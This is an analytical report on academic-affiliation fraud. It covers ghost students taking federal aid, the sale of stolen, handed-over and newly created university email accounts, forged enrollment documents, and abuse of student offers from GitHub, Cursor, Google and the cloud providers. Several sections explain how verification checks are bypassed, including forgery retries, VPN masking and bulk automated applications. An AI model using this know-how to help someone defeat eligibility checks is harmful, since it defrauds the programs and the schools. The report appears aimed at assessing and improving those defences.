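Aid fraud extends well beyond California. On October 29, 2026, the Justice Department announced charges against five people in Nebraska, Virginia and New Jersey. They were the first charges from Operation Ghostbusters, an investigation that covers more than 40 cases. According to ABC News, prosecutors accused the five of conspiring with foreign nationals in apparently unrelated schemes to take a combined $2.9 million in student aid. The Nebraska defendant pleaded not guilty.

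TechSpot's *"Ghost students" stole millions in federal aid* (2026) reported that the fraudsters enrolled fake students under stolen American identities. Many of the victims had gone straight from high school to work, so the Education Department had no college records to check the applications against. The fraudsters used AI to complete coursework and sometimes to make it look like someone was attending class online. This weakens a method that California's colleges depend on, because teachers who look for students who do no work will miss fake students who submit assignments.

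The Education Department identified more than 830,000 potentially fraudulent accounts, and the Justice Department estimated losses of close to $130 million, or about $157 per account, if all of them belong to ghost students. One defendant allegedly received more than 700 refunds worth about $1.44 million, or roughly $2,000 each. The Justice Department's estimate makes sense only if most of the 830,000 accounts never produced a payment. These are also federal aid accounts, which a person can open without getting a college email account, so they can't be counted as fake college accounts.

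Estimates of the fraud's size differ. The FBI has identified more than $32 million in losses and believes the true total is substantially higher, while allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) put the alleged fraud at $200 million. Arrests have continued, and McClallen's *Operation Ghostbusters* (2026) reported that Kenya had arrested five people over an alleged $1.8 million scheme. In a separate case, *Detroiter Pleads Guilty in $16M Federal Student Aid Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Michigan) describes a fraud that lasted a decade.

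Government claims about prevented fraud are harder to assess. The U.S. Department of Education announced that it had prevented $1 billion in aid fraud since January 2025, partly by requiring identity checks for certain first-time applicants. It credited a new identity policy with preventing more than $171 million in California. Hadsell told CalMatters that the policy had no impact there because most of the colleges were already doing what it required. N2N's chief executive, Kiran Kodithala, said there was "no basis" for the $171 million and estimated that his own company had prevented over $34 million. His figure is far below the department's, though he sells the software and not every college uses it.

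### The missing count of working addresses

None of these figures measures how many fake applicants received a college email address and kept it. An application that the filter stops may never lead to a mailbox, and the aid losses do not include fraudsters who want only a mailbox. The Chancellor's Office defines email account fraud but gives no number for it.

The closest figure comes from Kim Rich, who teaches criminal justice at Pierce College in Los Angeles. She told The College Fix in 2022 that about 36% of the student IDs her college had issued in one week belonged to fake students. IDs are closer to accounts than applications are, because the college has already issued them. But the evidence is weak. It is one professor's estimate for one week, and it does not show how many of those students had a working mailbox or how soon the college closed it.

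A state audit may narrow the gap. The California State Auditor's *2025-119 California Community Colleges* sets out a plan to count how many fictitious students colleges enrolled, rejected, or later removed in each year from 2020. The auditors will also examine whether the colleges' fraud controls could keep out legitimate students. In June 2026 the auditor listed the report as in progress and due that fall, but it does not appear to have come out by early December. Its count of enrolled fakes would be more useful than a count of suspicious applications, but it would omit fake applicants who got a college email address and never enrolled, unless the auditors also look for them.

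A full count would also need to record how long each mailbox stayed open. In a plan included in the CCCApply guide, one California district would start removing a student's account after she had gone an academic year without registering for a class. A ghost student who registered once and escaped notice could therefore keep her address for at least a year. By renewing her software license just before the mailbox closed, as a graduate can, she could get about two years of free software. The college could close the mailbox sooner if it caught her, but that alone would not cancel a license she already had.

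## The trade in stolen, lent and resold academic accounts

People can buy academic email accounts. Sellers get them by stealing passwords, persuading students to hand over their logins, or creating new accounts in a school's email system. An email check accepts all of these accounts because it confirms only that the applicant can read the mailbox, not that the school gave it to them.

How long a buyer can keep the mailbox depends on who else can get into it. For free software, a short time may be enough. A buyer who receives one JetBrains confirmation link and loses the mailbox the next morning could still use the tools until the one-year license expired, unless JetBrains discovered the fraud. He would need another mailbox to renew.

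### A test purchase on Taobao in 2014

The most direct evidence that the trade works dates from 2014, when Claud Xiao and Rob Downs, analysts at the security company Palo Alto Networks, searched for "edu mailbox" in Chinese on Taobao, China's largest online marketplace for sales between individuals. According to the company's *Stolen Email Accounts of World’s Top Universities*, they got 99 results, with accounts from 42 universities in ten countries. Nineteen of the universities were American, including Harvard, MIT and Stanford, and 14 were in mainland China or Hong Kong. Prices ranged from ¥0.98 ($0.16) to ¥2,400 ($390.80).

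Sellers guaranteed that the accounts worked and explained what to do with them. Some advertised access to university libraries, and others advertised student discounts at retailers such as Amazon and Apple. The most popular listing was for a Microsoft student developer account, which let the buyer unlock a Windows phone without paying the usual fee. It had sold at least 569 times, so there was already a market for the kind of benefit GitHub and JetBrains give students.

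One seller offered new addresses at a chosen .edu domain for ¥27 ($4.40) and charged another ¥13 ($2.12) to let the buyer choose the username. Xiao and Downs bought a custom account to test whether such offers were real. Four hours later the seller confirmed that the address was active, and they logged in and sent an email from it. They did not report what they paid, but their address began with "claud", so with the username charge it would have cost ¥40 (about $6.50) at the advertised rates.

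The purchase showed that a seller could supply a working .edu mailbox in an afternoon. It did not test the stolen accounts, because the address was new and came from an institution outside the list of 42. Xiao and Downs did not report trying to claim a student discount with the address. A completed purchase is better evidence than a count of advertisements, even though Palo Alto Networks sells security products and gains when universities worry about theft.

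The company reported the listings to Taobao on August 27, and Taobao removed some of them. A Quartz reporter who searched the site soon afterward still found advertisements for Amazon's student offer and for unlocking Windows phones, but none for library access (*For $390 you can illegally buy an elite university email account*).

### Stolen passwords

A buyer of a stolen account usually shares it with its owner. One Taobao seller told Palo Alto Networks that all his accounts belonged to active students, and that only the buyer and the student would have access. The buyer could read the mailbox as long as the student didn't notice. Another seller offered enough personal information about the owner for the buyer to take over the account, but a student who is locked out has good reason to call the university's help desk.

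The university can end the buyer's access once it knows about the theft. Jisc, which runs Britain's academic computer network, advises universities in its guide *Compromised credentials* to disable the account, reset the password, check the second login factor and end any open sessions.

A stolen login may circulate for years before anyone acts on it. On November 11, 2026, emailed bomb threats disrupted schools in Italy, and reports linked them to two university addresses, one Egyptian and one Taiwanese. Hudson Rock, a security company that collects stolen credentials, found both addresses in its records. According to its *School Bomb Threats*, the passwords saved on a computer linked to the Egyptian address had been in criminal hands since October 2021, five years before the threats. Hudson Rock could not establish that the sender used those passwords.

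The Taiwanese university suspended its account after noticing an abnormal volume of outgoing mail. Someone who uses a mailbox to pass an email check sends nothing and receives one or two messages, so the university has much less to notice. Purdue University accounts were among those for sale in the Taobao listings. After the listings came to light, a Purdue spokesman told Inside Higher Ed that universities could not track accounts used only for online discounts but could detect buyers who tried to enter Purdue's own network.

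A student whose account was stolen may discover the theft when she applies for the same benefit as the buyer. If the buyer has already used her address for GitHub's student program, GitHub will reject her because it allows only one account per address. She would probably complain about this false rejection and expose the earlier false acceptance, but only if she wants GitHub's student tools.

The largest published figure for stolen academic logins is a 2017 count by the Digital Citizens Alliance, a nonprofit, based on data from the security company ID Agent. EdScoop's *Cyber-criminals share millions of stolen higher-education email credentials* reported that ID Agent had found 13,930,176 email addresses and passwords from the 300 largest American universities and colleges in eight years of searching the dark web, the part of the internet that requires special software to visit. They sold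 for $3.50 to $10 each, according to Nextgov's *14M University Email Accounts for Sale on Dark Web*.

The researchers could not verify whether the accounts were valid, and they identified some as fake. Many of the passwords came from breaches at unrelated websites where people had registered with their academic address. These passwords would open a university mailbox only if the person had reused them there. Those breaches probably explain why ID Agent's total jumped from 2.8 million in 2016 to almost 14 million a year later, so the increase is weak evidence of how well universities protected their own systems.

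The figures for MIT give a rough idea of how much of the total was useless. Paganini (2017) reported in *Are you searching for stolen US University email credentials?* that there were 2.81 listed MIT addresses for every current student or staff member. If each of those people had one address, at least 64% of the MIT entries must have been duplicates, inventions or addresses of people who had left. Some of those who had left may have kept working mailboxes, as many alumni do, but a buyer could not tell which.

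In May 2022 the FBI sent American colleges a warning titled *Compromised US Academic Credentials Identified Across Various Public and Dark Web Forums*. It described about 2,000 usernames and passwords that a seller had offered in late 2020 in return for bitcoin donations, and more than 36,000 .edu email and password pairs, some possibly duplicates, that appeared on a public messaging platform in May 2021. The FBI also reported that, as of January 2022, Russian criminal forums were offering logins to the internal networks of many American universities, some with screenshots as proof that they worked.

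The newest count comes from Britain, where Jisc's *Threat intelligence reveals increase in compromised credentials on the dark web* reported more than 144,000 username and password pairs from education and research in the 12 months to June 2026. Monthly totals ranged from 3,500 in January to over 26,000 in May and trended upward. The count includes credentials from some charities and public bodies that use Jisc's network, and Jisc used the announcement to promote its security services.

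Jisc's guidance explains why such totals exceed the number of working mailboxes. Criminals repost one another's lists to build a reputation, so an old password can look new. Some accounts were closed long ago. Malware that records what people type also captures their mistakes, including wrong passwords.

That malware can still yield more useful passwords than the website breaches behind the 2017 figure, because it can capture the password as a student logs in to the university itself. Nicole Stewart of Jisc said that many students bring their own laptops, which universities do not manage, so universities cannot see the malware on them (Times Higher Education's *Tens of thousands of university account logins found on dark web* (2026)). A second login factor, such as a prompt on the student's phone, should stop many buyers who have only a password, but none of the counts shows how many of the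 accounts had one.

### Logins that students hand over

A second login factor does not protect an account if the student approves the prompt for someone else. *Universities exposed to account takeover risk from contract cheating services* (Labrecque, 2026) describes how this happens at universities in the United States, Canada and Australia. Labrecque works for Okta, which sells login and identity software to universities, and investigated with security staff at the University of Sydney.

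The students hired services, which often posed as tutors, to do their coursework. Some students shared their passwords and approved the login prompts so the services could submit the work through the university's systems. The university's records showed, for example, a login from an address in Kenya and its approval from the student's usual location. Okta also saw signs that one phone was the second factor for several students.

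A student who shares her password with a cheating service still has her mailbox and can change the password at any time, so the service keeps its access only while she wants the help or fears the consequences of ending it. She might pay $75 for one assignment and then receive a demand for $1,000, with a threat to report her to the university. When students refused to pay, the extortionist almost always reported them. A report gives the university a reason to secure the account, so the extortionist probably loses access by carrying out the threat.

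Okta had not seen these groups use the accounts for anything beyond cheating and extortion, though Labrecque said they could also resell goods bought with student discounts. His research shows that students hand over working logins, including the second factor, but it does not show that the logins reach people who want free software. He also did not say how many students or accounts were involved.

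There is less evidence about students who sell an account or help a friend through a check. JetBrains staff raised sharing and selling only as a possible explanation for abuse at one school. A student helping a friend would not need to share her password, since she can open the confirmation message herself. The university would then see an ordinary login by the account's owner. But if she used her only email address this way at GitHub, she would give up her own free tools.

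### Accounts created for sale

Some sellers create new academic accounts, for example through fake college applications, so there is no student sharing the mailbox who might complain. A hacker who had once published thousands of academic logins told the Digital Citizens Alliance that most sellers "simply create and then sell them" instead of stealing them. He had no data, but if he was right, many of the credentials in the 2017 count never belonged to anyone at a university.

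Palo Alto Networks did not find out how its Taobao seller created the custom account. The seller let buyers choose any username and a subdomain, which suggests some administrative control over the school's email system. A seller with that control could also delete the account or change its password after being paid, so the buyer has to trust the seller and hope the school does not notice the account.

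Other Taobao sellers charged for email addresses from a .edu website where anyone could open an account. These addresses would pass a check that accepts every .edu address, but not one that accepts only listed school domains, unless the list included that website.

A created account can last until the school looks for accounts that nobody needs. Jisc advises its members to do this regularly, and its sample program flags any account that has been idle for 90 days. It would flag the account of a buyer who opens the mailbox only to renew a yearly license, along with the accounts of many real students who rarely read their university email.

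Sellers still advertise academic accounts openly. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026), published on August 3, surveyed 11 websites that sell online accounts of all kinds. One of them, a Chinese-language shop, listed .edu accounts on Google Workspace, Google's email and office service for organizations. Other shops sold ready-made AI subscriptions or cloud accounts, which let buyers skip the affiliation check. DomainTools, which sells data about internet domains, reported no test purchases, so its survey is good evidence that the accounts are advertised but not that they work. The survey also can't show what share of the market academic accounts make up, because DomainTools chose the sites as examples. Its earlier survey, *Account Trafficking Websites in December 2024* (2025), found more than 100 newly registered domains selling accounts in a single month.

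### Professors' accounts

Criminals also take faculty accounts. In March 2018, American prosecutors unsealed charges against nine Iranians connected with the Mabna Institute, a company in Tehran. *Sealed Indictment*, filed in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, alleges that from about 2013 they sent deceptive emails to more than 100,000 professors worldwide and got into at least 7,998 accounts, or about 8%. Of those accounts, 3,768 belonged to professors at American universities.

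The emails appeared to come from a professor at another university who had read one of the target's recent articles and was interested in the target's other work. A link led to a fake copy of the target's university login page that recorded the password. According to the indictment, one defendant personally broke into more than 1,000 accounts this way.

The group allegedly resold what it took through two websites. One sold stolen journals, theses and books to customers in Iran, including public universities. The other let customers enter foreign university libraries through the professors' accounts. The indictment does not say whether those customers could also read the professors' email, which they would have needed to pass an email check. The hackers had the passwords and probably could have passed one. A professor's stolen password would also pass a check that confirms faculty status through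 the university's login, unless that login required a second factor the thief did not have.

Prosecutors allege that the group sold access to professors' accounts at one New York university between May 2014 and April 2017. Individual accounts did not have to last all three years, because a seller with thousands of logins can replace the ones that universities close. Customers of such a service can therefore keep their access much longer than someone who buys a single account.

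A new indictment, unsealed on August 18, 2026, raised the number of defendants to 17 (U.S. Department of Justice, *17 Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign*, 2026). The charges are still allegations. Prosecutors say American universities spent $3.4 billion to obtain the material, but they do not describe all of it as a loss (Defense One, *DOJ charges 17 Iranians in cybertheft campaign*, 2026).

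The Mabna campaign against universities ran until at least December 2017, but attacks on staff accounts have continued. In 2025 Microsoft identified 11 hijacked accounts at three universities, which attackers trying to steal salary payments had used to send deceptive emails to nearly 6,000 addresses, according to ITPro's *'Payroll Pirates' target US universities, Microsoft warns*. Microsoft, which sells security products, blamed missing or weak two-factor authentication.

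### What the accounts cost

Almost all the published prices are asking prices, and they cover different goods. For comparison, the table includes *Malware Finances and Operations* (2023), which examined 599 advertisements for individual online accounts of all kinds.

| Date | What was on sale | Asking price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Academic accounts of all types on Taobao | $0.16 to $390.80 | Palo Alto Networks |
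| 2014 | New account at a chosen .edu domain | $4.40, or about $6.50 with a chosen username | Palo Alto Networks |
| 2017 | Email address and password from a large American university | $3.50 to $10 | Nextgov |
| January 2022 | Access to American university networks | A few dollars to several thousand | FBI |
| 2023 | Online accounts of all kinds | Median $7; 91% cost $1 to $30 | *Malware Finances and Operations* |
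| August 2026 | Google accounts at a shop that also sells .edu accounts | From $1.37 | DomainTools |

The 2026 figure, ¥9.9, is supposedly the shop's lowest price for any account, so its .edu accounts may cost more. Even that minimum is doubtful, because the shop listed its three-month-old accounts at ¥6.6.

On Taobao, stolen accounts cost more than new ones. Palo Alto Networks described accounts taken from real students as the most expensive type, although Inside Higher Ed reported the reverse. Quartz reported that the expensive accounts gave access to the libraries of leading universities, while the cheap ones were for Microsoft's developer program. Buyers therefore seem to have paid for the access an account gave. To pass an email check, they need only the cheapest working account at an accepted domain. The highest prices reported by the FBI probably reflect the same preference, since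 a login to a university's internal network is useful for ransomware and other attacks that bring in far more money than a student discount saves.

24/7 Wall St.'s *14 Million Credentials Stolen from US Universities for Sale on Dark Web* (2017) compared the $3.50 to $10 range for academic logins with a batch of email logins that sold for $0.000009 each, and attributed most of the difference to student discounts. But the price per login in a huge batch is bound to be lower than the price of one account. The academic range was ordinary compared with the individually sold accounts in the 2023 study, which had a median price of $7.

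None of these sources gives a price for a professor's account or for a student's help in passing a check. The listed prices understate the cost of a working mailbox because some of the logins sold don't work. If one in five works, a buyer paying $10 each will spend $50 on average to get a working one. That is still far less than the $12,000 value GitHub gave its student pack in 2019.

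## Forged enrollment documents in student software programs

Someone without an academic email address can try to pass a student check with a forged enrollment document, since GitHub, JetBrains and SheerID all accept documents from at least some applicants. The forgery exploits the reviewer's assumption that the school produced the document in the submitted image.

### What a reviewer can check

SheerID accepts the usual schedules, transcripts and dated ID cards, as well as tuition and registration receipts. It accepts a student visa, financial aid letter or entrance exam card only with one of those documents. It refuses undated IDs and screenshots of emails. An applicant can combine several documents if no single one shows her name, her school and a current date.

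Because the print date does not count, a graduate cannot pass the check by ordering a new, genuine copy of her old record. The rule does not stop edited copies, since a person who can change the name on a transcript can also change the term.

SheerID does not explain which documents its software decides on and which go to a person. In its instructions to students, it promises an email within 20 minutes. SheerID could read a document in that time but could rarely get an answer from a registrar.

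SheerID also uses document review for applicants who look suspicious. SheerID's *Protecting your exclusive offer* gives the example of someone who claims to attend Harvard but connects from Russia, and suggests asking that person for a document. This makes an impostor do more work, but it also sends them to the one check where the applicant supplies all the evidence. Clients can add identity proofing for more protection and decide how far to favor quick approvals over preventing abuse, so the strictness of SheerID's verification varies by program.

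Reviewers who check student documents from thousands of schools usually have no genuine examples to compare them with, because each university designs its own cards and transcripts and can change them at any time. Reviewers can still check the spelling of the school's name, whether the dates make sense, and whether there are signs of editing. These checks can show that a document looks like something a school might issue, but only the school can confirm that it issued the document.

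A document reviewer has the least to go on when the school is new to the vendor. According to SheerID's spring update (2026), high-school students and teachers abroad can add a missing school themselves and then upload a document, so the first document SheerID receives from that school may come from the person who wants the discount. SheerID reported in its winter update (2026) that it now uses software to research requests to add a school. This research may establish that the school exists but not what its ID cards look like.

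### Cheaper forgeries and what the fraud figures count

Forging a student card used to take some skill with image-editing software, or a template made by someone who had that skill. Applicants who use the same template submit nearly identical files. SheerID searches for these files with a tool called Similar Document Detection, which also looks for traces of digital editing (SheerID, 2025). The tool used to surface reused forgeries every 24 hours, but by winter 2026 it was doing so every hour, and analysts were updating its rules around the clock.

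Matching documents against earlier copies limits how long a forger can reuse a template. It should help less against image-generation tools, which can give every applicant a different card and so leave no earlier copy to match. The reviewer then has to find a flaw in the image itself. Colleges have the same difficulty with transcripts from other schools, and AACRAO, the American registrars' association, lists AI-generated documents among the methods behind the rise in fraudulent applications.

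Companies that check identity documents have published figures on forgery, mostly for government IDs. In Entrust's *Deepfakes social engineering and injection attacks on the rise*, digital forgeries made up 35% of document fraud in 2025, up from an average of 29% from 2022 to 2024. Physical counterfeits were more common, at 47%, but Entrust considered the digital ones more sophisticated and attributed this to AI tools available online. National ID cards made up almost half of the fraudulent documents. These cards are easier to check than a student card from an unfamiliar college because they have a standard design that a checker can learn.

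The 35% is a share of the fraud that Entrust detected. It could have risen because people made more digital forgeries or because Entrust got better at spotting them, and forgeries it missed are not in the data. The same limits apply to figures from Veriff, another identity-checking company, which flagged 4.18% of the checks it processed in 2025, according to BetaNews' *One in 25 digital identity checks flagged as fraudulent*. Its rate in the EU and UK rose from 4.29% to 9.77% in a year. To learn how many forgeries get through, a company would have to mix known forgeries with genuine documents, submit them and count the mistakes. Entrust's newer report, *The Professionalization of Fraud*, uses data up to August 2026 and concludes that no single technology can stop every attack. Entrust sells several of the technologies it recommends combining, though the advice is reasonable.

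SheerID's own figures are mostly dollar amounts. In August 2025, SheerID (2025) announced new software to detect forged documents and said it was saving its customers $300 million a year. It also attributed 42.5% of fraud attempts to AI, without naming a source or saying what kind of fraud it meant. Reyes wrote in *Drive Loyalty and Protect Exclusive Offers with AI-Powered Verification*, on the company's blog, that SheerID had prevented more than $4 billion in theft of reward codes, which customers use to claim discounts. At $300 million a year, that would take over 13 years, so the two figures probably count different things.

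Neither sum can be converted into a false acceptance rate. The money saved depends on what each discount was worth and how many rejected applicants would have used it. It would also rise if SheerID rejected more honest students and counted them as fraud.

### GitHub's live photographs

In 2019 GitHub let students upload an image of their proof of enrollment and tried to answer within two weeks, with extra time for documents that needed translating. More recent applicants have had to photograph the document through GitHub's website. The University of Connecticut's guide *Verify Academic Status* tells students to hold their ID card up to the webcam.

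GitHub explained the change in the forum thread *I can't upload documents for students developer pack*. It would prefer students to be on campus when they apply, but remote learning made that impractical, so it asked for a live photo. GitHub has also added other requirements, each of which tests something different, though it doesn't specify in its help pages which forgeries they are meant to stop.

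The live photo makes it harder to submit an edited file or a picture copied from the internet. It shows that some object was in front of a camera during the application, but not who made the object. A blurry webcam picture can also hide flaws that a reviewer would have noticed in a clear scan, and the photo loses anything useful in the original file, such as a digital signature. JetBrains has instead asked GitHub-approved students who had trouble with their licenses for an officially issued PDF confirming enrollment in the 2025/2026 academic year.

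**The location check** compares where the applicant seems to be with where her school is. SIUE SIM Lab's *GitHub Verification Process*, a university course page, advises students to turn off any VPN (a service that hides a user's location) and to apply over the campus network if they can. The check is most useful against someone who applies from another country, including a seller who handles applications for many schools from one place. It doesn't catch an impostor who lives near the university he names, and it can wrongly reject a student who takes her courses from abroad.

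GitHub also compares the name on the document with the names in the applicant's profile and billing information. This would catch someone who borrowed a friend's genuine student card and left his own name on the account. But applicants enter their own profile and billing details, so a match shows only that the application is consistent, unless GitHub also confirms the billing name with a bank.

Fox Valley Technical College's *Set up GitHub Education Account* has students turn on two-factor login before they apply. This makes an approved account harder to steal and probably slows down people who open accounts in bulk, but it doesn't test the enrollment document.

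Real students say these requirements have kept them out. The student who started the thread *Solved* counted more than nine automatic rejections, including one because the system had misidentified the student's location. GitHub's support staff recommended turning on two-factor login and updating the billing information. Another student read the thread, switched to a phone camera and was approved immediately, even though the pictures were worse. In 2024 a user on GitHub's education forum reported 16 rejections in a row for a missing date or name, although the document contained both.

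Matching the names does not always help. In *GitHub Student Developer Pack* (2026), GitHub refused an applicant whose full name matched on the document, the profile and the billing page. The applicant suspected that the problem was the picture quality of the browser camera, which was the only way to submit anything. In *Document uploading issue* (2025), the applicant attended a fully online university and had no paper document to photograph. The reply was to try again with a live photo of any accepted document, because GitHub did not offer manual reviews. A student in *Student Developer Pack* (2025) was also told, after several rejections, that manual reviews were not available.

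These complaints come only from people who chose to post, and outsiders cannot confirm that all of them were eligible. Still, random error is unlikely to explain the long runs of rejections. If the software wrongly refused a random 10% of genuine applications, an honest student's chance of being refused nine times in a row would be about one in a billion. Something about these students' cameras, documents or schools probably caused the same error each time, so applying again could not fix it, though a person looking at the document might have.

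Repeated attempts may help a forger more than an honest student, because the forger can change the document after each refusal. If every new version had a 10% chance of passing, the forger would have a 27% chance of success within three attempts and a 65% chance within ten. A program can reduce this risk by limiting the number of attempts, but this also locks out honest students whose documents are refused because of a poor camera.

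GitHub cited sustainability, rather than fraud, when it cut the choice of Copilot models for students in March 2026.

### Cursor's free student year

In May 2025 Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, offered verified students around the world a free year of its Pro plan. The plan normally cost $16 to $20 a month, according to AlternativeTo's *Cursor makes its Pro AI coding plan free for a year*, so each approval was worth up to $240. SheerID verified their student status. Cursor also required a payment card to bill them for extra use.

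Cursor soon withdrew the offer from some schools and countries. In Cursor's *Student Discount*, a forum thread that month, staff explained that non-students could get educational email addresses much more easily in some countries than in others. The company's main concern was therefore email addresses, and it did not mention forged documents. A list that one user copied into the thread from Cursor's website still had 41 countries but no longer included Brazil. Staff said they would add countries once they could confirm that only real students would pass. Taken literally, that would require a check that never accepts a non-student, which no affiliation check in use can guarantee.

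Cursor took Pro away from users it said had bypassed the country restrictions. It also emailed students who had verified in countries it no longer supported, saying it was revoking their plans because of abuse. It then reversed its decision about this second group because it did not want to punish real students, but said it might ask them to verify again with additional steps.

By then the emails had reached people who said they had done everything properly. One wrote in the *Student Discount* thread that they got a fraud notice even though SheerID had accepted their official proof of enrollment from Korea National Open University. In *International Students Losing Verified Discounts*, Khang Minh described losing a discount in Vietnam without seeing any evidence or getting a chance to appeal. Cursor said it had chosen whom to email by country, so even good documents could not protect a student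 from getting a notice.

To prevent abuse, Cursor also required students to sign in with the address SheerID had verified. One forum user said that people in Vietnam were getting into poorly protected student mailboxes and using them to claim the discount for their personal accounts. The rule makes this less attractive, because anyone using a stolen mailbox has to tie their Cursor account to an address they could lose at any time.

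The rule also affected students with two email addresses. A student at the University of Texas at Austin had two addresses for the same inbox, and verified one with SheerID but used the other for Cursor. SheerID approved the application in March 2026, but two months later the student still did not have the discount.

By 2026 only students in the United States with .edu addresses could apply to Cursor's student program, and only once in their lives. Under Cursor's *Student Verification FAQs*, they were to use original documents from the last three months and avoid screenshots and web pages saved as PDFs. Cursor's staff could not overrule SheerID's verification decisions, and students described being sent back and forth between the two companies. One complained that SheerID had accepted the same .edu address for YouTube and Google's Gemini.

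Some complaints are harder to classify. A student at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany blamed a name mismatch, because the university had recorded a short form of the student's legal name. SheerID rejected a Turkish ID card, a Turkish passport and a German visa, and then the student ran out of attempts. None of these documents comes from a school, so none would have met SheerID's published requirements on its own. Cursor's rules also excluded students in Germany by then. The mismatch may have been real, but this was not a false rejection under the program's rules. Anyone counting false rejections from forum posts would have to sort out many such cases.

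Users also alleged large-scale resale. *Report student discount domain abuse* accuses merchants in China of registering free email addresses at three universities, disguising their location to get past SheerID, and selling the resulting Cursor accounts in large quantities. Another user blamed the resale of fraudulent student credentials in China. Neither gave figures or evidence. If the first allegation is right, requiring a .edu address would not have prevented the fraud, because all three universities' addresses end in .edu.

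On June 25, 2026, Cursor closed its student discount to new students. Students who already had the discount keep it until their plan expires. Cursor's *Student discount* gives two reasons for the closure: the program "had become a target for fraud" and had kept the company from reaching students globally. It does not state how many accounts were fraudulent.

Undergraduates can now get credits and discounts at campus and online events, while graduate students, researchers and educators can request credits through a form. The separate form makes sense because SheerID's student check cannot distinguish a first-year undergraduate from a doctoral student. The documents students upload do not usually show their level of study, so a company that wants to reach researchers would need to ask for other evidence.

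A much smaller seller had already given up on student licenses. In *Inquiry Regarding Discounted and Complimentary Licenses*, the developer of a plugin for JetBrains' tools wrote that free student licenses had grown to between 60% and 70% of sales, and that non-students were abusing them. Many programmers are students, and free licenses appeal to them, so the percentage is not a fraud rate.

### Google's student AI plans

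Google offered students in the United States and 51 other countries and regions a free year of AI Pro, then limited the offer to the United States. Students elsewhere who had already claimed it could finish their year. Google gave no reason for the change. Possible reasons include fraud and the cost of serving so many free users.

Google's check may since have become less strict. MacRumors' *College Students Can Get a Free Year of Google AI Pro* (2026) described a new round of free student plans in August, open until December 31. After the free period, AI Pro costs students $19.99 a month and the more limited AI Plus costs $4.99. Students must verify their status with a valid school email address "when requested". If Google asks most applicants for nothing more, few impostors will need to forge a document.

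*Please stop the free student promos*, a paying customer's post on Google's developer forum, describes a website that automatically got its users approved as students for Google's offer. The site's live data supposedly showed about 200 fake students passing every ten minutes, which would be 28,800 a day at that pace. But the ten-minute figure comes from the site itself, whose operator had reason to exaggerate, and the customer did not say how long the pace lasted. The official reply thanked the customer and promised to share the observations with the relevant teams.

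Other users made similar allegations. One in Morocco reported seeing constant advertisements for year-long Google AI accounts at about $5, when AI Pro costs nearly $240 a year. *AG Pro Quota Limits because of Abusive Users* describes screenshots of people switching to a new account whenever they reached a usage limit, and says that one of them had more than 1,000 accounts. If the $5 price is real, the sellers must be getting each approval for less than that, which would be difficult if each one required a carefully forged document.

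SheerID has dealt with automated attacks on some of its programs. In spring 2026 it introduced a background test that blocks bots, which is off unless a client requests it. It also gave clients the option of sending discount codes only by email, because scripts could collect codes from the approval page. These features make the kind of attack the forum users describe more believable, but they are not evidence that Google was a target or that the figure of 200 is correct.

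In October 2026, some students who had paid to upgrade from free Google AI Plus to discounted AI Pro lost both plans, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Google AI Pro upgrades are turning into a costly headache*. Google canceled the upgrades and issued refunds the students had not requested. Google's support staff sent some cases for further verification, but Keverenge did not attribute the cancellations to fraud, and they may have been a billing error.

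SheerID's *Verification Service Definition* says that when the vendor finds significant fraud, it may correct both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals. A client can then cancel subscriptions that it should never have granted. However, SheerID lets clients delete uploaded documents after as little as seven days. This protects students' privacy, but if SheerID learns to recognize a forgery a month later, a client that chose the shortest period will have no images left to check.

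## Fraudulent accounts in cloud credits and hosted AI models

A person who poses as a student to get a free code editor has little use for a second copy, but cloud credits are worth collecting in bulk. A cloud credit is an amount, usually in dollars, that a provider deducts from a customer's bill for rented processors, storage or queries to AI models that run on the provider's machines. Google's *Terms of Service for Teaching, Learning, and Research credit programs* forbid recipients to sell or transfer their credits, but a fraudster can spend the credits and sell whatever they buy. Each additional account is worth as much to the fraudster as the first, which is a good reason to automate applications.

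For years, fraudsters mostly used cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency. Mining uses processor time to earn coins, and renting processors normally costs more than the coins are worth, so it is usually profitable only when someone else pays. In January 2023, Palo Alto Networks reported that one group had opened more than 130,000 accounts on GitHub, Heroku and other services to mine with free and trial computing. At its peak in November 2022, the group opened three to five GitHub accounts a minute. These were not student accounts, but education programs also restrict mining. Microsoft bans mining with its student credit, and Google allows it only with written consent.

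Hosted AI models have since given fraudsters something easier to sell. Many people already pay for these models by the token (a fragment of text, often shorter than a word), so a reseller with free credit can undercut the official price.

### How Microsoft, AWS and Google check students

Microsoft's Azure for Students gives $100 in cloud credit to spend within 12 months and doesn't require a payment card. Applicants affirm that they are at least 18 and study full-time at an accredited, degree-granting institution, then confirm their school email address. Microsoft takes their word for their age and full-time status. It excludes people taking massive open online courses, but someone with a university address from a short course could claim to be a full-time student. Students can renew every year, so a graduate with a lifelong university mailbox could keep collecting the credit.

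Since August 2025, students at schools in Microsoft's teaching-software program have received that software through Azure for Students by signing in with their institution's ID, according to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Azure for Education*.

Teachers have reported false rejections in Microsoft Tech Community's *azure credits for students*. Microsoft refused several students at one vocational school even after they confirmed their addresses, and apparently didn't allow a second attempt. A lecturer elsewhere wrote that students had been unable to enroll since the university changed its name. An outdated list of school domains could explain the second case, though nobody confirmed it.

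Microsoft has also restricted what students can do with the credit. A reply in Microsoft Tech Community's *Azure for Students* (2025) said that students could now use data centers only in certain regions, because of capacity, local rules and Microsoft's allocation for free accounts. Teachers say students are also limited to four virtual processors. In April 2026, a Microsoft forum moderator told a student that the regional policy was blocking Azure OpenAI, a hosted-model service that Microsoft advertises to students (Varshney, 2026). These limits make a fraudulent account less valuable, but the stated reasons do not include abuse.

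AWS, Amazon's cloud business, once ran a similar program, AWS Educate. As AWS originally described it, students received $35 in credit, or $100 if their school had joined. Each member school named a contact, who gave AWS the domains that identified current students and faculty. AWS could also ask the contact to help verify participants. A school's contact is more likely than a volunteer editing a public list to know which domain the school's alumni use.

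AWS has since dropped both the credit and the check. In 2022 it reopened Educate to anyone aged 13 or older with any email address. Educate now provides guided labs, each with a fixed number of hours, in a closed practice environment. AWS said it wanted to reach minors and people without credit cards. Timed labs have little resale value, so AWS has much less need to check whether users are students.

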